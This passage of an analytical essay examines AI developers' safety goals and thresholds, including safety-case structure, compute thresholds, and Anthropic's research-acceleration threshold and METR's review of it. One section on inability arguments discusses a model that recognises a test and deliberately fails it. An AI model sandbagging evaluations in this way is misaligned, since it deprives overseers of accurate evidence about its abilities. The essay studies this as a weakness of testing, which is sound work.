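|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cheapest route worth having? | Unclear | Partly: finding the easiest flaws | Often not a safety gain: a more capable model | Hardly: training on similar scenes |
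| Partial credit? | Not in the goal itself | Possible with planted flaws | Yes | Yes |
| Unseen material and independent judge? | Outside researchers, but unnamed | Not specified | Many tests are public | Separate audits, but by the same company |
| Success on a second task? | Mixed in early work | Mixed | Varies | Yes for advice, no for similar dilemmas |
| Just beyond present methods? | Far beyond | Doubtful by 2027 | Usually | Yes |
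| Consequences settled in advance? | No | No | Rarely | No |

Famous goals can still help people work together on alignment. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals, which it describes as a "forcing function" for projects that involve many departments. Amodei used the 2027 goal to urge other companies, universities and independent researchers to join in, because he thought success was more likely if the whole scientific community took part.

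Deadlines also have a justification in alignment that they lacked in chess. Chess programmers could take forty years to beat the world champion without putting anyone at risk. Amodei thought that AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it unacceptable to deploy them without understanding how they work. If he was right about the timing, a solution in 2035 would come too late. But needing a solution by a certain date doesn't make it achievable by then, and the 2027 goal seems to reflect a confusion between the two.

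Public goals help outsiders hold a company to account. Fortune could investigate OpenAI's promise of computing power because OpenAI had published a figure. Anthropic's roadmap includes a record of changes, so anyone can see that the company moved the deadline for some ambitious security projects from May to September 2026.

In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building a system that could find ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. By January 2027 the system's findings had to be more substantial than those of all the people in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal early, on 6 October 2026. Anthropic compared the system with the best human entry on eight questions for each of three versions of its biological weapons safeguards, and the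 system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. The system took one or two days, while the people took weeks or months. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had chosen the standard in advance and the opponents were outsiders.

The roadmap's alignment goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", had a less clear outcome. Anthropic kept the constitution public and up to date and made interpretability part of its assessments, but tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It reviewed samples of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, found nothing that existing checks had missed, and stopped reviewing them routinely. On 19 October it retired the goal in its current form while it considered "which goals are most effective for alignment". Most of the goal consisted of activities, which a company can complete without learning whether its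 models are better aligned.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects more broadly to commitments of this kind, complaining that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for the safety of its models and then decides for itself what a good argument is. The same criticism applies to any alignment goal that a company both sets and judges. OpenAI's plan to let other researchers decide whether it had succeeded was better in this respect, though OpenAI never carried it out.

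Independent evaluators inside the companies could do some of this judging. Anthropic has said it will publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support them, including who should pay and how to protect their independence. These evaluators could plant flaws in a model without telling its developers, then count how many the developers find. They could repeat this every year with new flaws, much as CASP uses new proteins.

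## Thresholds in safety cases and safety policies

Governments and companies have set thresholds, such as an amount of computing power or a doubling in the speed of research, to mark when an AI model has become dangerous enough to require more protection. Developers want to reach research milestones, but they would normally rather stay below these thresholds. To show that it is still below one, a developer usually has to argue that its model lacks a particular capability.

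### How a safety case is built

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model does not make cyberattacks much more dangerous. It uses an inability argument, that the model could not do serious harm even without safeguards. A developer can instead argue that its safeguards would stop the model (control), or that the model could do harm but reliably won't (trustworthiness). Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest of these arguments and the one developers mostly relied on at the time.

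The argument starts from a claim that is too vague to test. The developer splits it into narrower claims, then replaces each of those with a claim about a test, and each step adds an assumption.

| Step | Example | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Someone has decided how much risk is acceptable |
| Narrower claims | It poses no unacceptable risk through familiar attacks or new kinds of attack | The list is complete, and the small risks do not add up to a large one |
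| Risk model | It cannot help a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice | No easier route to serious harm exists |
| Proxy task | It does badly at exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws | The exercises resemble real attacks |
| Evidence | It scores no higher than an apprentice | The testers got the best out of the model |

A developer can't write a test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so it has to monitor how people use the model and promise to revise the safety case if it finds a new one. The main advantage of the template by Goemans and colleagues is that critics can point to the exact assumption they reject. Goemans and colleagues don't claim that the template guarantees safety.

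### Failing to find an ability

An inability argument depends on testers trying to make a model do something and failing, so it has the weakness that Hayes and Ford found in the Turing test. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task on a fraction *p* of attempts, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 300 attempts all fail, testers can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. But if the true rate is 0.1%, all 300 attempts will fail about 74% of the time, and a criminal who makes 5,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once.

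Extra attempts do not help much if the testers are using the model badly. Anthropic's record of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or keeping the best of several answers. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have hidden much ability, but readers could not have known from the original test scores that the testers had left them out.

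Jones and Bergen included ELIZA in their Turing tests to check that the interrogators could spot a machine at all. Safety testers could run a similar check by training a model to hide a known ability and asking a second team to bring it out. If the second team can't, its failure to find dangerous abilities in other models is weak evidence that those models lack them.

A model that recognises a test weakens the evidence further, because it may fail on purpose. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model without the ability always fails their test, and a model with it fails 10% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability drops to 9%. If a model with the ability would recognise the test half the time and deliberately fail, it would fail 55% of the time, and a failure would lower the probability only to 35%. Repeating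 the test may not help much, since a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again.

Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests are no longer strong evidence that the risk is low. *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that passing does not prove the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models are available before such studies finish. The evidence against inability is more direct for cyberattacks. An inability argument has to hold without safeguards, and Claude models broke into real computer systems when testers switched off the safeguards against hacking.

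### Training compute as a first filter

Testing every model thoroughly would be very expensive, so lawmakers have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models need attention. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) explains that the EU AI Act places requirements on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a transparency law for leading AI developers, uses a threshold of 10²⁶. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and the figure doesn't depend on how thoroughly anyone tests the finished model.

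Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, though, and a fixed amount of it buys more capability every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better algorithms make training about six times as efficient each year. If a result takes 10²⁶ operations today, then after *t* years it will take

10²⁶ / 6^*t*.

If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, then in about 15 months a developer could match a model that just crosses California's line today with a tenth of the compute, or 10²⁵ operations (6^*t* = 10, so *t* = log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years). The sixfold figure is uncertain, but if efficiency only tripled each year, the same change would take about 25 months.

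Anthropic's models show that this is already a practical problem. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

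According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects this to bring more of Anthropic's models under the rules than most rivals' models, because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently.

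A lower threshold covers many more models. Kumar and Manning estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concluded that regulators would have to deal with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. Regulators therefore have reason to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but also to raise it as large training runs become common, and no fixed threshold can meet both needs.

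A compute threshold is easiest to defend as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use compute to pick out models that may be risky, then require notification, tests and risk assessments, whose results would help decide which precautions a model needs. A false alarm then leads to some unnecessary paperwork and testing, whereas a dangerous model that falls below the threshold may get no scrutiny. This is a good reason to set the threshold low and keep the first round of tests small enough to run on a few hundred models. The argument is weaker for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing centres. backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored centres may soon be enough to train dangerous models.

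Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would promise not to pass each limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Better algorithms improve loss, as does more compute, so a limit on loss would catch some progress that a limit on compute would miss. But Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A limit on loss alone would therefore miss progress from that stage.

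### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Developers also set thresholds for what a model can do. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stricter safeguards once its models reached certain levels of ability. One of its later thresholds, which has been reworded several times, concerns AI that speeds up AI research, since people might then have too little time to notice and correct mistakes.

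| Version | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerate "effective scaling" |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, now separate levels with their own safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that progress means AI capabilities overall and not researchers' productivity |
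| 3.4, July 2026 | A model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part |

Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached the entry-level researcher threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. Critics will suspect that the company changed the threshold because its models seemed to be getting close to it. In Anthropic's defence, the pace of progress is more closely tied to the danger than the ability to do a junior employee's job.

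The April clarification makes the threshold much harder to reach, though it looks minor. Cotra (2026) explains why with a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute, so if only algorithms improve faster, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so a threefold speed-up in algorithms requires a ninefold speed-up in labour. Cotra guesses that the real figure is now about tenfold, because researchers make the easiest improvements first. On the same assumptions, AI that doubled researchers' productivity would raise the overall pace by only 20% to 30%. Anyone who had read version 3.0 as being about productivity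 would have expected AI to reach the threshold far sooner.

### METR's assessment and Anthropic's decision

In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research (METR, 2026). One of the report's main sources was a staff survey that was too small and framed in a way that made the answers hard to interpret.

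METR then got much closer access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. In findings published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

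The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gave 1.4. The threshold of two falls inside the confidence interval, so we cannot tell from the index alone whether Anthropic had crossed it.

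METR had other evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up its competitors. This concern is reasonable if faster AI research is itself the danger, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's reading of the evidence.

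In its August risk report, Anthropic described the acceleration as "less than a factor of 2". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that by METR's calculation the private version of that report implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's statement was true, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the figure was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

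Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though this was uncertain. The next day, in an amendment to its share prospectus, it told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

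These statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where Anthropic's research is heading. The policy allows either observation or expectation to count. Zinner points out that expectation is useful because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. If confirming a doubling takes six months of data, the models will by then have made as much progress as they would have made in a year at the old pace. But Anthropic did not publish the forecasts behind its decision or specify which future models it had in mind.

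### The six design questions applied

The six design questions from the historical comparison suit this threshold with some adjustment, since Anthropic had reasons to avoid reaching it.

The easiest way to stay below the threshold would be to choose a method of analysis that gives a low estimate. Defensible estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company that wanted a figure under two could easily have found one. It could also have disputed how much of the speed-up was due to AI. Anthropic did neither in November, but another company might.

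The threshold does well on partial credit, because people can follow progress towards it before it is crossed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces how estimates in Anthropic's documents rose from at least 1.5 in September to about 1.7, before METR estimated 1.9. An announcement that the threshold had not yet been crossed would have hidden this rise.

The judgement was only partly independent. METR is an outside organisation and, according to Bot Mutiny, took no payment for the work, but Anthropic controlled what METR could publish and made the final decision. Other outsiders could do little to check that decision. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. That argument fails only when the unreleased models are included.

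It is also unclear whether the result would hold for messier work, which may be speeding up less, because the index mainly covers tasks with clear answers. A better measure may be hard to find, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

A research target should lie just beyond present methods, but a threshold should also leave time to prepare. Anthropic adopted the doubling as a threshold in February 2026, and METR thinks the company may have crossed it by mid-July. Five months is very little time to build protections against AI-driven research, so the threshold was probably too close to what the models could already do.

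Anthropic's answer is weakest on what happens once the threshold is met. It plans to record its critical AI development work, use AI to look for threats from both people and AI systems, and carry out security research and alignment assessments. It recommends more demanding measures to the whole industry, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". When it announced that it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications" and did not specify what it would now have to do differently.

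### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's wording

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its highest research threshold at a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months. AI would have to produce an improvement equal to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A research agent better than any human scientist would also meet this threshold. OpenAI's lower threshold applies when a model helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would.

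Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates, but it doesn't specify how large the acceleration must be. Another level is for AI that could fully automate any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost.

A threefold speed-up would therefore pass Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's highest one, and Google DeepMind would have to decide what "substantially" means. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's speed tests also describe acceleration that has already happened, whereas Anthropic can act on a forecast. The three companies could measure the same progress and reach different decisions, so it is difficult to use any of these thresholds as a signal for the industry to act together.

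### Acting too late or too early

A threshold can cause harm by triggering too late or by stopping useful work, and the best level depends on what each mistake costs. If needless protection costs *E* and late protection costs *L*, acting is the better bet once the probability that a developer has crossed the threshold exceeds

*E* / (*E* + *L*).

If the loss from late protection (*L*) is 20 times the loss from needless protection (*E*), the developer should act once the probability that protection is needed reaches about 5%. If the protection is so burdensome that *L* is only twice *E*, the developer should wait until about 33%. Keeping better records takes little effort and should begin early, while halting a training run needs stronger evidence. A single threshold for all measures will therefore trigger some too late or others too early.

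Developers may act too late. In its November filings, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. Developers may also stop useful work, as when ALPAC's strict definition of machine translation helped end support for systems that people were using. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stop alone, those "with the weakest protections" will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research. A company in a race has an obvious interest in believing this, but it is still a serious objection to a threshold that binds only one company, though a much weaker one to a law that binds all of them.

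The main argument for fixed thresholds is that a company agrees to them before it knows what meeting them will require. Anthropic says its earlier policy led it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and it put the relevant safeguards in place in May 2025. Outsiders can also check a fixed commitment more easily than a promise to use good judgement.

The argument for case-by-case judgement is that people write thresholds before they understand the systems involved. Anthropic found its preset levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and the 10²⁶ limit shows how quickly a precise number can go out of date. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the move away from hard commitments. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy, even if people had the impression that it was binding itself. But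 a company that can revise its policy can also relax it under commercial pressure, which is when a fixed commitment would be most useful.

Fixed thresholds seem better suited to deciding when outsiders must examine a model, while judgement seems better suited to deciding what should happen next. The company also needs a rule for cases where the evidence is unclear. In the cases Anthropic found ambiguous, it introduced the relevant safeguards without waiting for proof that a model had crossed the threshold. If it had applied the same rule to AI-accelerated research, the estimate of 1.97 would have been enough to justify adding protections from August 2026, about three months before it announced that it had met the threshold.
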